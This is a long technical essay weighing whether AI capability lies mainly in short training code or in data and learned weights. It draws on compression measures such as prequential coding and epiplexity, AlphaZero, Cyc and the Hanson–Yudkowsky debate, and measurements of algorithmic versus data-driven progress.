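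Culture complicates the comparison with chimpanzees more than the count of bits. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that when a generation of animals dies, everything it learned is lost. Humans pass on much of what they learn, so each generation can build on earlier discoveries. Our species is a few hundred thousand years old, and for most of that time people with nearly the same genome as ours had no farming or writing. Part of the gap between a chimpanzee and an engineer therefore comes from accumulated knowledge that is not in DNA. This weakens the argument that a small change to a learner produced an enormous jump in ability. The change may have mattered mainly because it allowed knowledge to accumulate.

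Byrnes stresses how much people can do without inheriting it from their culture. Children who grow up without a grammatical language will create one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did with a new sign language. This is good evidence that culture doesn't supply everything, but it gives little support to the idea of a uniform cortex, because it fits a specialised instinct for language at least as well as a general learner. Creating the language also took a group of children, who could learn from one another.

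### A short text from a very long search

Even if the human learner is short, evolution took a long time to produce it. Zador describes evolution as an outer loop of learning, which drew on the lives of quadrillions of animals over hundreds of millions of years. Each life tested a slightly different genome, and the results influenced which variants spread. This search may have used far more computation than any single brain performs, so the genome, like training code, can be short and still have been very hard to find.

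Cannell thinks evolution should favour a general learner over many specialised ones, because short solutions are exponentially easier to find and because copying each extra bit of DNA takes energy. The second reason looks weak. One lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as long as ours, so copying extra DNA can't take very much energy. The first reason is stronger, but it applies to blind search for a complete solution. Natural selection can build up a long solution in small steps if each step helps, and an instinct that helps a newborn survive is such a step. But natural selection searches slowly and inefficiently, whereas researchers can calculate which changes to a network's weights will reduce its error and can copy ideas from one design to another.

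If the genome contains thousands of instincts, the general part of the learner may be much shorter than the brain's share of the DNA. A machine wouldn't need the instinct to dig a burrow, for example. It also wouldn't need the DNA that builds synapses and the chemicals that carry signals across them, which Cannell expects to take up most of the brain's share. But Zador doubts that we can just remove the instincts, because he thinks they provide the structure that lets animals learn quickly. For example, infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, which may help them learn who is who. If Zador is right, a learner without the instincts would be shorter but would need more data.

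## How code, data and computation share the information in a trained model

A learner with few built-in instincts must get the missing information elsewhere. For a language model, we can estimate how much of that information could have come from the training code and how much from the text. The same calculation gives a strange result for programs that learn a game through self-play, because it leaves out computing time.

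### A bound on the complexity of the weights

Since running the training code on the same data again reproduces the weights, code and data together are a description of them, and the shortest description can't be longer:

$$K(\text{weights}) \le |\text{training code}| + K(\text{data}) + |\text{random seed}| + c.$$

This follows from a general rule, which *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives as K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c. Running a program f on an input x adds at most the complexity of f, plus a constant c.

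The training code includes the library functions it uses, so it may be a few megabytes for a large model. K(data) is the complexity of the training data in the order the learner reads them. The seed is included because a network starts with random weights. Software normally generates these from a seed of, say, 64 bits, so billions of starting weights add only 64 bits. If the developers tossed coins to set the weights instead, each toss would add a bit. The constant c covers the few instructions that join the parts.

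Large training runs are often not exactly repeatable, because small differences in timing between chips change how sums are rounded. The bound would have to include a record of those differences, but they are very unlikely to contribute to the model's skill.

### Sending a model without sending its weights

K(data) is incomputable, but any compression method gives an upper limit on it, and a good predictor can be used to compress data well. If a predictor gives probability q to the item that comes next, a standard method can store that item in about −log<sub>2</sub> q bits, but decompressing the file also requires the predictor.

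The obvious solution is a two-part code, which contains the weights θ followed by the data as compressed with them. Its length is

$$L(\theta) - \log_2 Q_\theta(\text{data}),$$

where L(θ) is the number of bits for the weights and Q<sub>θ</sub> is the probability that the model gives to the data. Two-part codes work badly for neural networks because the weights take up so much space. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, showed that a prequential code can do far better. The name is short for "predictive sequential". They imagine that Alice wants to send Bob the labels of some images that he already has:

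1. Alice and Bob start with the same training code, the same seed and therefore the same untrained network.
2. Alice compresses the first batch of labels with the network's current predictions and sends the result.
3. Bob decompresses it. Both now train their networks on this batch and get identical new weights.
4. They repeat this with the next batch until Alice has sent all the labels.

Bob ends up with the labels and the trained network, although Alice never sent a single weight. The total length is

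$$L_{\text{preq}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_{i-1}(x_i),$$

where p<sub>i−1</sub> is the model after training on the first i − 1 items. This is the sum of the model's errors on each item just before it learned from that item.

Blier and Ollivier compared several codes on 60,000 handwritten digits (MNIST) and 50,000 small photographs (CIFAR10), each with ten possible labels. Lengths are in thousands of bits:

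| Code | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Labels without any model | 199 | 166 |
| Two-part, 32 bits per weight | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Two-part, compressed weights | over 400 | over 14,000 |
| Prequential | 4.1 | 45.3 |

Bob gets the 60,000 digit labels from a prequential code of about 500 bytes, along with a network that classifies 99.5% of new digits correctly. So a network with a great many weights can have a short description. A large network can also memorise random labels, but almost no set of random labels has a description shorter than the labels themselves, whatever code is used.

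Saving length this way takes more computation, since Bob has to repeat the whole training. Large networks also predict poorly at first. On the photographs, the best network needed 5,000 images before its running total fell below the length of the plain labels.

### A trillion tokens

For a language model, the prequential length can be read off the training curve. Suppose a model reads a trillion tokens once, with an average loss of 2 nats per token over the run. A nat is the unit of loss when we use natural logarithms, and equals 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits. The code then takes

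$$10^{12} \times \frac{2}{\ln 2} \approx 2.9 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bits} \approx 360\ \text{gigabytes}.$$

At three to four bytes per token, the uncompressed text would fill three to four terabytes. A megabyte of training code is 1/360,000 the size of the compressed text, and the seed is too small to matter. By this bound, practically all the information in the weights may come from the data.

But the bound is very loose here. The example model's 70 billion weights fill only 140 gigabytes, so its complexity can't be much more than that. Most of the 360 gigabytes must describe details of the text that aren't stored in the weights. Even a perfect predictor could not foresee which name a novelist would choose, so the code needs bits to record every such choice.

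We can separate what the model learned from what it could not predict by compressing the same text with the final model and subtracting that length from the prequential length. The difference, called the regret, is the area under the loss curve above the final loss. If the loss never falls, the area is zero and the model has learned nothing. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the expected regret is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights, given the distribution of weights that the training produces. The proof covers networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly. A language model that reads its text once does not fit it that closely, so its regret is only an estimate of the description length of its weights.

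Finzi and colleagues apply this estimate to published scaling laws, which are formulas for how the loss falls as models and datasets grow. For a very large language model the loss after D tokens is about E + (D<sub>0</sub>/D)<sup>β</sup> nats, with E = 1.69, D<sub>0</sub> = 1.49 billion and β = 0.285. The area above the final loss is then

$$\int_0^{D}\left[\left(\frac{D_0}{u}\right)^{\beta}-\left(\frac{D_0}{D}\right)^{\beta}\right]du=\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,D_0^{\beta}\,D^{1-\beta}.$$

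For a trillion tokens, the structure that the model learns comes to about 11 gigabytes, and the text compressed with the final model comes to about 330 gigabytes. The learned structure is only about 3% of the total, but it is still 11,000 times as large as a megabyte of code.

### How many bits the weights hold

Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, found a way to describe a trained model without paying for the exact text. A student network trains only on text that it generates itself, and a teacher network, which learns from real text, selects what the student reads. At each step:

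1. The student generates a numbered series of random batches of text, using a seed that the receiver also has.
2. The teacher accepts one of them, by a rule that makes the accepted batches look like random samples of the teacher's own output.
3. The code records the number of the accepted batch, and the student trains on that batch.

The receiver can generate the same batches from the seed, so it needs neither the teacher nor the real text. If teacher and student make the same predictions, the teacher can accept the first batch, and encoding the step takes almost no bits. In general, it takes roughly as many bits as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how much their predictions differ.

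For models with 100 million weights, this code used between a tenth and a hundredth as many bits per token as the prequential code. For language models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio that uses computation efficiently, Qiu and colleagues needed close to one bit per weight, and fewer as the models grew. Their largest models had about a billion weights, but if the pattern continues, the code for a model with 70 billion would take up less than 9 gigabytes, compared with 140 for the model's file. The method describes the student, which is a close copy of a normally trained model, not that model itself. Searching for acceptable batches would take far too long in practice, so they calculated the code's length without producing the code.

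They also found that, among models with the same loss, larger ones had shorter codes. Larger models learn more from each token, so they need less information to reach a given loss. The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to how much a model has learned.

The number of weights limits how much a model can memorise. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (*How much do language models memorize?*, 2025) trained transformers on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and measured how much shorter each string became when compressed with the trained model. As the amount of training data increased, the total reduction levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the bits in a weight file do not hold information about the training data.

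Other measurements are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li of about 2 bits per weight for invented facts. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports at most 2.00 bits per weight for an adapter on Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open language model. An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained on top of a finished model, and its true capacity may be higher than this figure. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per weight for small transformers that memorised random labels. The capacity of a weight evidently depends on the network, the task and the length of training.

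Even at 3.6 bits per weight, the 70-billion-weight model could store only about 32 gigabytes, less than a tenth of the size of the compressed text, so it can't simply be a copy of its training text. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full. Beyond that point, adding more text made them memorise less of each passage and rely more on general patterns.

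### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, used no outside training data. Its predecessor AlphaGo had started from records of human Go games. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules and self-play alone, and after three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaZero then extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). It was in one respect more general than AlphaGo Zero, because it did not use the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board gives an equivalent position.

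AlphaZero has one neural network, which looks at a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Training starts from random weights and repeats a cycle:

1. For each move, the program explores possible continuations, guided by the network, and tends to choose the move that it explored most.
2. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends.
3. It adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the results of the search, and its estimates closer to the actual result of the game.
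4. The improved network guides the next games.

The cycle works because a search normally finds better moves than the network would choose without one, so in each round the network has a slightly stronger player to imitate.

In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, after about four hours of training. It used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate games, and the full run took nine hours and 44 million games. AlphaZero then won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the other 72. Critics objected to the match conditions, but in a longer match published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost 6. It also beat the shogi program Elmo and, by a smaller margin, AlphaGo Zero. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, calls AlphaZero the first to show that a program could be both general and strong.

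AlphaZero's skill is largely in its network. DeepMind's 2017 paper *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* reports that AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. AlphaZero could win with so few because its network was good at identifying which positions were worth examining.

For AlphaZero's weights, the bound has no data term, because the program generates its own games. According to Finzi and colleagues, the rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes. If the training code and the library functions it uses take up a megabyte, then K(weights) is at most about a megabyte, although the network has tens of millions of weights. By this measure, nine hours of training added no information to what was already in the code, but nobody could learn how to defend a difficult endgame by reading that code.

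This is because K ignores computing time. With unlimited time, we would not even need the training. A minimax program plays perfectly by following every line of play to the end, assuming both sides choose their best moves. The program is very short, but its running time grows exponentially with the size of the board.

### Adding time to the measure

Leonid Levin proposed a measure that includes computing time:

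$$Kt(x) = \min_{p}\,\{\,|p| + \log_2 t(p) : U(p) = x\,\},$$

where t(p) is the number of steps that program p takes to print x. It is roughly the logarithm of the number of steps that Levin search needs to find x.

Because Kt counts the logarithm of running time, doubling the time adds only one bit. Training the 70-billion-weight model on a trillion tokens takes about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, which adds 79 bits to a description that is gigabytes long. AlphaZero's training would add a similar number. Kt is useful for comparing search times, but its time term barely changes the total description length.

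Charles Bennett's logical depth, from 1988, measures the time itself. It is the number of steps that a nearly shortest program needs to produce x:

$$\mathrm{depth}_s(x) = \min_{p}\,\{\,t(p) : U(p) = x,\ |p| \le K(x) + s\,\}.$$

The allowance s is a small number of extra bits. A million zeros are shallow because a short loop prints them quickly. A million coin flips are also shallow, because their shortest description is practically the string itself, which a program only has to copy. AlphaZero's weights are probably deep. A program that contains them can print them at once, but it is far too long to fall within the allowance, and the only short program we know of repeats the training. Nobody can rule out a short program that produces them faster.

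Depth measures how much computation went into the weights, but not whether that computation was useful. A program could scramble a string of bits for nine hours and produce an equally deep string that is useless for playing chess.

### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of what an observer with limited computing time can learn from data. They call it epiplexity, from "epistemic complexity". Let X be the data and T the time limit. Among all probabilistic models that run within T, choose the program P* that minimises the length of a two-part code:

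$$P^* = \arg\min_{P}\left\{|P| + \mathbf{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}.$$

Epiplexity, the length of P*, measures the structure that the observer can find. Time-bounded entropy, the expected length of the data when compressed with P*, measures what still looks random to the observer.

For example, this differs from the older measures on the output of a good pseudorandom generator. That output has low K and low Kt, since a short program prints it quickly from a short seed. But Finzi and colleagues prove that it has almost the maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity for observers who lack the seed and are limited to polynomial time.

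They estimate epiplexity by training networks of many sizes and taking the one with the shortest total code at each computing budget. One set of experiments used cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. Any such rule can be written in eight bits. The networks had to predict the state of 64 cells after 48 steps:

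| Rule | Behaviour | Epiplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | repeats itself | low | low |
| 30 | looks random | low | high |
| 54 | complex moving patterns | high | medium |

The three generating programs are equally short and have the same running time, so neither property predicts how much a network can learn from their output.

In another experiment with rule 54, epiplexity at first rose with the computing budget, probably because larger networks learned more of the moving shapes and what happens when they collide. Above a certain budget, epiplexity dropped abruptly, and the networks that wrote out the intermediate states did best. They had apparently learned the short rule and applied it step by step. With a small budget, the short rule takes too long to run, so the best available substitute is a long list of patterns.

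Chess has the same kind of trade-off between length and time:

| Computing time allowed | Shortest known strong player | Rough length |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per move | AlphaZero's search with its trained weights | tens of megabytes or more |
| Enough to repeat the training | The self-play code | a megabyte or less |
| Exponential in the size of the board | Minimax | about a kilobyte |

So for a player who has to move within a minute, the weights contain information that the code does not. Fortnow similarly points out that a language model's weights store the results of months of computation that nobody could repeat for every question.

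Finzi and colleagues also compared kinds of natural data, using five billion tokens of each and 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations. Web text had the most epiplexity, which may help explain why training on text gives a model such widely useful skills. Records of chess games came next, then small images, in which over 99% of the information was random. Networks also had more to learn when each chess record gave the final position before the moves. After further training, these networks were better at judging who was ahead, though no better at chess puzzles.

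High epiplexity does not guarantee that the structure is useful for a particular task. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, Finzi and colleagues prove only that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, which is very slow. The gigabyte estimates for text depend instead on what neural networks happen to learn, and a much shorter program that is fast enough may exist. Finzi and colleagues think simple programs might model natural data by simulating physics, but only with more computation than anyone could have.

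### Where capability lives

| Measure | Language model | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| K or Kt | nearly all in the data | in the code and rules |
| Logical depth | in the computation | in the computation |
| Epiplexity, with too little time to retrain | in the weights, which took it from the data | in the weights, which took it from the computation |

People who say that capability is in the data and weights can therefore point to K for language models and to epiplexity for both systems. AlphaZero is the better example for those who emphasise a short core. In the takeoff debate, some people have cited AlphaGo Zero as evidence that one simple learner can replace much hand-built machinery. But board games have exact rules and a computer can tell who won, so the program could easily generate unlimited practice games. No similarly short and fast program generates the world that people write about.

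None of these measures shows how much a better learner would help. The training code is a tiny part of the total in bits, but if a programmer reverses one sign in it, each adjustment will make the predictions worse, and the model will learn nothing from its 360 gigabytes. Small improvements can also have large effects. If a change of a few kilobytes lowers the average loss over the trillion tokens from 2.0 to 1.9 nats, the prequential code becomes 18 gigabytes shorter, which is millions of times the length of the change.

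Solomonoff induction could never gain that much from a few kilobytes of built-in knowledge, but a practical learner can, because it misses patterns that an ideal learner would find. How much more current learners could gain this way depends on how far they are from the best that their computing budgets allow, which can't be inferred from the length of their code.

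## The case that capability lives in data and learned weights

One can accept that training code is short and still think the learning algorithm matters little. On this view, an AI system is capable mainly because it knows a lot, and most of the work of building one is supplying that knowledge. A better learning algorithm would then not cause a sudden jump in capability, because it would still have to acquire all that knowledge.

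### Lenat, Hanson and Cyc

The argument is older than language models. In the 1970s and early 1980s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote programs that made discoveries by applying rules of thumb, but they stopped making them once they had exhausted their initial rules. His best-known program, Eurisko, found possibilities that people had missed, but it needed human judgment. The 2023 obituary *Douglas B. Lenat* traces his next project to this experience, which convinced him that machines could not be truly intelligent without common sense. In 1984 he began Cyc, an attempt to write down common sense as formal rules, such as that you can't be in two places at once and that you hold a coffee cup with the open end up. Lenat expected Cyc to eventually contain enough knowledge to learn by reading.

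Hanson relied on Lenat's conclusion in his 2008 debate with the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected a few deep insights to matter far more. Hanson argued that architecture, the general design of a thinking system, is overrated, and that AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little. After the two debated again in 2011, he added in *Debating Yudkowsky* (Hanson 2011) that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements, and that AI has usually advanced when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power. He therefore thought it quite unlikely that one team could find an architecture that would take its AI from tiny to taking over the world within a few weeks.

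Cyc did not turn out as Lenat hoped. In 1986 he estimated that it would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years. Liu, in *Cyc*, puts the total after 40 years at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, and sees no evidence of general intelligence. Cyc had practical uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic in which doctors could ask in ordinary English for patients who suited a clinical study, and the system was supposed to find them and show its reasoning. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, does not expect Cyc to replace language models but thinks someone still has to do what Lenat attempted. Cyc never learned quickly on its own, though, and Hanson conceded in 2011 that it might have too little content, or the wrong content or format.

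A rough calculation suggests that "too little" was a large part of the problem. At 100 characters per rule, 30 million rules would fill 3 gigabytes, about a thousandth of the trillion-token training text considered above. People working at Cyc's pace would need about two million person-years to write as much as that training text contains. Language models avoided this labor by learning from text that people had already written for other purposes.

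Their success counts against Hanson on one important point. He expected AI systems to be able to use Cyc's orderly entries well before they could use ordinary writing, but the opposite happened. A program with almost no built-in facts learned from web pages, without anyone first entering knowledge by hand. Hanson was right, though, that a capable system would need an enormous amount of content and that much of the progress would come from running older methods on better hardware.

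### Many competences

Some psychologists doubt that intelligence is a single thing. In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, Tooby (2015) argues that any program that improves thinking in one domain makes it worse in others, and infers that there is no master algorithm for general intelligence. In his account, evolution built human intelligence by bundling "idiot savants", programs that are each good at one domain, such as spatial relations or emotional expressions. The brain also needs ways to translate between these programs and decide which to trust. For example, when Tooby had climbed halfway up a cliff, his terror of falling conflicted with his need to reach safety.

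Language models are hard to reconcile with this law if it applies to learning algorithms. One training method now produces a single set of weights that can translate, write programs and answer questions about medicine. The law may still hold for the mechanisms inside the trained model, which could be a large collection of specialised tricks. Tooby would then be right about what intelligence consists of, but a short learning algorithm could produce all of those tricks.

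The psychologist Steven Pinker made a related argument in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published in 2022 with a reply. Pinker accepts that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but he compares the general factor behind this to a magazine's overall rating of cars. A car with a better engine may also tend to have a better sound system, but the rating doesn't explain how engines work, and nobody could design a "supervehicle" by extrapolating it. He thinks AI's successes came from engineering aimed at particular problems. He argues that deep learning would not cure cancer, because we can't train a network on half a trillion diseases and their cures.

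Aaronson answers that a 19th-century sceptic could have raised the same objection to computers, asking why one device should be able to play music, keep a calendar, order food and do difficult calculations. Yet a general-purpose machine turned out to be possible. The analogy only partly supports the short core hypothesis. A universal computer can be very simple, as Tromp's 29-byte interpreter shows, but programmers had to write separate software for each of those jobs. A learner can get the equivalent of software from data, though for some problems, such as Pinker's example of cancer, there is not much data to learn from.

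In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) explain why the result of learning should be long even if the learning algorithm is short. They note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. They then compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Three rules are enough never to lose at tic-tac-toe, although the game can go in 255,168 ways. Nobody knows a short way to judge a Go position at a glance, and any small set of rules leaves out many others that would still improve play noticeably.

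Lillicrap and Kording expect a broadly capable system to be harder to compress than a Go program, since people can play Go, recognise objects and do much else. Adults know, for example, that balloons are rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song is about red ones. No general principle implies these facts. People can recognise roughly 30,000 categories of objects, and may know far more than a few bytes about each.

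This argument works well for facts but less well for skills. The rules of skilled play in a game like Go are incompressible only for a player with limited time, as minimax shows. Lillicrap and Kording also report that researchers could shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, to about 100,000 numbers, but not easily further. At four bytes each, these take up 400 kilobytes, not much more than nanochat's code. But ImageNet has only a thousand categories, and none of them is for clowns.

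### How much cheaper training became

If knowledge matters more than the learning algorithm, better algorithms should explain only a modest part of recent progress. Researchers usually measure this progress by how much the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls each year. They call this decline "algorithmic progress", although better data can also cause it.

Estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls vary widely. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of language models and found that it fell by about a factor of three a year, or roughly 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates a faster decline for 2023 to 2025. For each capability level, it fits a line through the models that reached it with less compute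 than any before. The median of these lines implies a 16-fold decline per year, and a weighted average implies 60-fold.

A 2026 review by the research group Epoch AI estimates the rate at about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. These figures depend on uncertain estimates of training compute, since companies often don't publish it. Ho's model also assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that because of this assumption the true rate could be as much as nine times slower.

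A tenfold gain each year would mean a millionfold gain between GPT-2 in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3 almost six years later. Epoch AI finds it hard to see how algorithms alone could explain this, because the two models are not very different in design. It considers two explanations, which may both be true. A few innovations may have become more valuable as training runs grew, and much of the gain may have come from data.

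### Two ideas that gained from scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the first explanation in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They ran ablation experiments on a small modern transformer, replacing one component at a time with an older version and measuring how much more compute the network then needed to reach the same loss on unseen text. The components included the optimizer, the method of encoding word positions, and the normalization steps that keep the numbers inside the network in a manageable range.

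Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Gundlach and colleagues compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the type of network it replaced. All the changes together, including the change of network, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for better datasets, better vocabularies and mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their weights for each token, raises the total to about 76-fold. That leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

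These experiments were very small, however, and the transformer's advantage grows with scale. An LSTM reads text in order and has to carry everything it remembers in a memory of fixed size, whereas a transformer can look back at each earlier token within its window. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at many sizes, up to 29 million weights for the transformer. The loss L fell with training compute C according to

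$$L - 1.9 = A\,C^{-\alpha},$$

where 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model can avoid. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. To halve the avoidable loss, an LSTM therefore needs about 31,000 times as much compute, while a transformer needs about 1,700 times as much. Each halving multiplies the transformer's advantage by 18. A transformer with several components from before 2018 had an exponent of 0.089, so the later refinements hardly changed how it scaled.

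The other idea that helped more at larger scale was a better rule for choosing a model's size. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most additional compute on larger networks. With ten times the compute, a developer following their advice would use about 5.4 times as many weights but only 1.9 times as much data. The 2022 paper on the Chinchilla model found that weights and data should grow equally, to about 3.2 times as much of each.

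Gundlach and colleagues extended these results to a typical large compute budget for 2023, 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. They attribute a 352-fold gain to the transformer, 3.7-fold to the Chinchilla rule and 2.6-fold to everything else in their calculation. Together these multiply to about 3,360-fold, which is within a factor of 6.5 of Ho's estimate. Because the gains multiply, they compare them on a logarithmic scale, where the transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of the total.

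The total is very uncertain. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10<sup>17</sup> operations, so the calculation extends the curve by a factor of more than 100,000. Changing the difference between the two exponents by up to 25% in either direction would put the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the measured loss at 10<sup>16</sup> operations held fixed. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule still account for most of the gain throughout that range.

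The results also show that algorithmic progress can be an artefact of the comparison. If a company trains the same kind of modern transformer every year with a growing budget, the transformer's efficiency rises by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs of the same performance, but does not rise at all compared with ordinary transformers. A steady trend in the statistics may therefore come from a few old ideas and more hardware rather than new discoveries.

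### What better data contributed

Gundlach and colleagues trained and tested every network on the same collection of web text, so their experiments could not show the effect of better data. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Epoch AI considers his argument the best case for this position. Companies have moved from training on barely filtered web pages to training on carefully processed and often synthetic text, aimed at the tasks they want a model to do well. Qwen3, a Chinese model of 2025, has nearly the same architecture as Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better on benchmarks. Part of that improvement may be narrow, since a model can get better at a benchmark by practising similar questions.

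In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the two causes by experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building and training a model and one public dataset. They trained models on all 49 combinations and tested a smaller set with up to 10<sup>19</sup> operations. They scored each model on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss, because losses on different datasets are not comparable.

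At the largest budget, changing from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one improved efficiency 12-fold, whereas changing the recipe improved it 3.7-fold. The 2019 dataset contained about nine billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 dataset started as scrapes of the whole web, which were filtered by a classifier trained to select text that would improve a model. The two gains overlap, as in the ablations. Patel and Han report a combined gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, well below the 44-fold that multiplying the two gains would give.

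Data may matter less than this for the largest models. Patel and Han suggest that a small network benefits from clean text because it has little capacity to waste, while a large one can learn from almost anything. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model has to be trained on the same text many times. The results also depend on the benchmarks. Models trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes computer code, patents and legal opinions, scored much worse than those trained on the 2019 dataset, probably because the tests were mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English.

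Karpathy's nanochat is another case in which data made a large difference. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019, and by early 2026 nanochat matched its score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, guesses that this factor breaks down as follows:

| Cause | Reduction in cost |
|---|---|
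| Cheaper hardware | 6-fold |
| Better learning algorithms | 5-fold |
| Optimization for the particular hardware and setup | 2.5-fold |
| Better data | 8-fold |

Byrnes did not test this split and stresses that he has no experience training language models. He offers it only as a check that his general account is plausible. Later improvements to *nanochat* are consistent with data playing a large role. In March 2026, a change of dataset cut training time by 27%, from 2.76 to 2.02 hours. The two improvements before it had each saved about 5%.

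The studies by Gundlach and colleagues and by Patel and Han measured different things, though they seem to disagree about what matters most. Patel and Han started with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their experiment leaves out the most valuable change Gundlach and colleagues found. Gundlach and colleagues held the data fixed and measured only how well a network predicts text. Since 2019, better data has probably contributed more than changes to the learner at the scales Patel and Han tested. Nobody has run a comparable experiment covering the whole period from LSTMs to current models.

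### Distillation and expert-made data

Some of the most effective training data comes from other models. In distillation, a small "student" model trains on the outputs of a larger "teacher". These outputs can be finished answers, or the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible answer, which contain more information than the right answer alone. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer weights. According to Epoch AI, training it took about 3% of the compute used to train the teacher.

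This looks like a thirtyfold gain in efficiency only because the calculation leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation reduces the compute needed to match an existing model, but the developers of the most capable model have no better teacher to use. Very high estimates of algorithmic progress, such as MIRI's, are explicitly about this kind of catching up, so they don't measure how fast the best models improve. Byrnes thinks distillation also explains most of the fall in the cost of running models of a given quality, which by one estimate has been about threefold a year.

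Distillation supports the view that capability lies in what a model has learned. If a smaller network can acquire most of a larger network's skill from examples alone, the skill can't depend on the exact network. But the smaller network still needs a learning algorithm that can pick up the skill from those examples, and in practice it uses much the same one as the larger network.

When no existing model can demonstrate a skill, companies often pay people to demonstrate it. Surge AI, which sells human-made training data, had revenue of more than a billion dollars as of August 2025, at least five times what Cyc cost in 40 years. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including simulated workplaces in which models practise tasks. Hashimoto says in *Back to the future*, a Stanford lecture on language models, that simple algorithms achieve a lot in this stage of training if the data is right.

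In a sense, Lenat's project has returned on a larger scale, with worked examples and practice tasks in place of logical rules. *The sample efficiency black hole* (Patel, 2026) describes AI's capabilities as a galaxy held together by a "black hole of data". Patel suspects that models have become only a little better at learning from a given amount of data, and that most of their improvement came from training on a wider range of data.

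### Does this count against a short core?

The data would have been much less useful without a few ideas about how to learn from it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that developers still using the LSTM in 2023 would have needed hundreds of times as much compute to get the same performance from the same text. Patel and Han also warn against concluding from their own result that work on models was unimportant. Training can become unstable or run out of memory as networks and training runs grow, and they think this work mainly helped by making larger amounts of compute usable at all. Their experiments could not measure that benefit because even their largest runs were small.

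These ideas are short. Karpathy's 200-line program contains a transformer, and the Chinchilla rule fits on one line. If two changes of a few kilobytes produced most of the gain from algorithms, that is evidence for a short core and against Hanson's claim that most of the value comes from many small innovations. His claim better fits the work on datasets, which consists largely of repeated small improvements in collecting and filtering data.

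The transformer was a short idea with a large effect, but it did not produce a very large jump when it appeared. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that its advantage was about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. The compute used for notable models was growing about 4.1-fold a year, so this advantage was worth roughly three years of growth. The estimate may be too high, because it compares the transformer with a basic LSTM and ignores later LSTM versions. The rest of the 352-fold advantage arrived gradually, as compute budgets increased.

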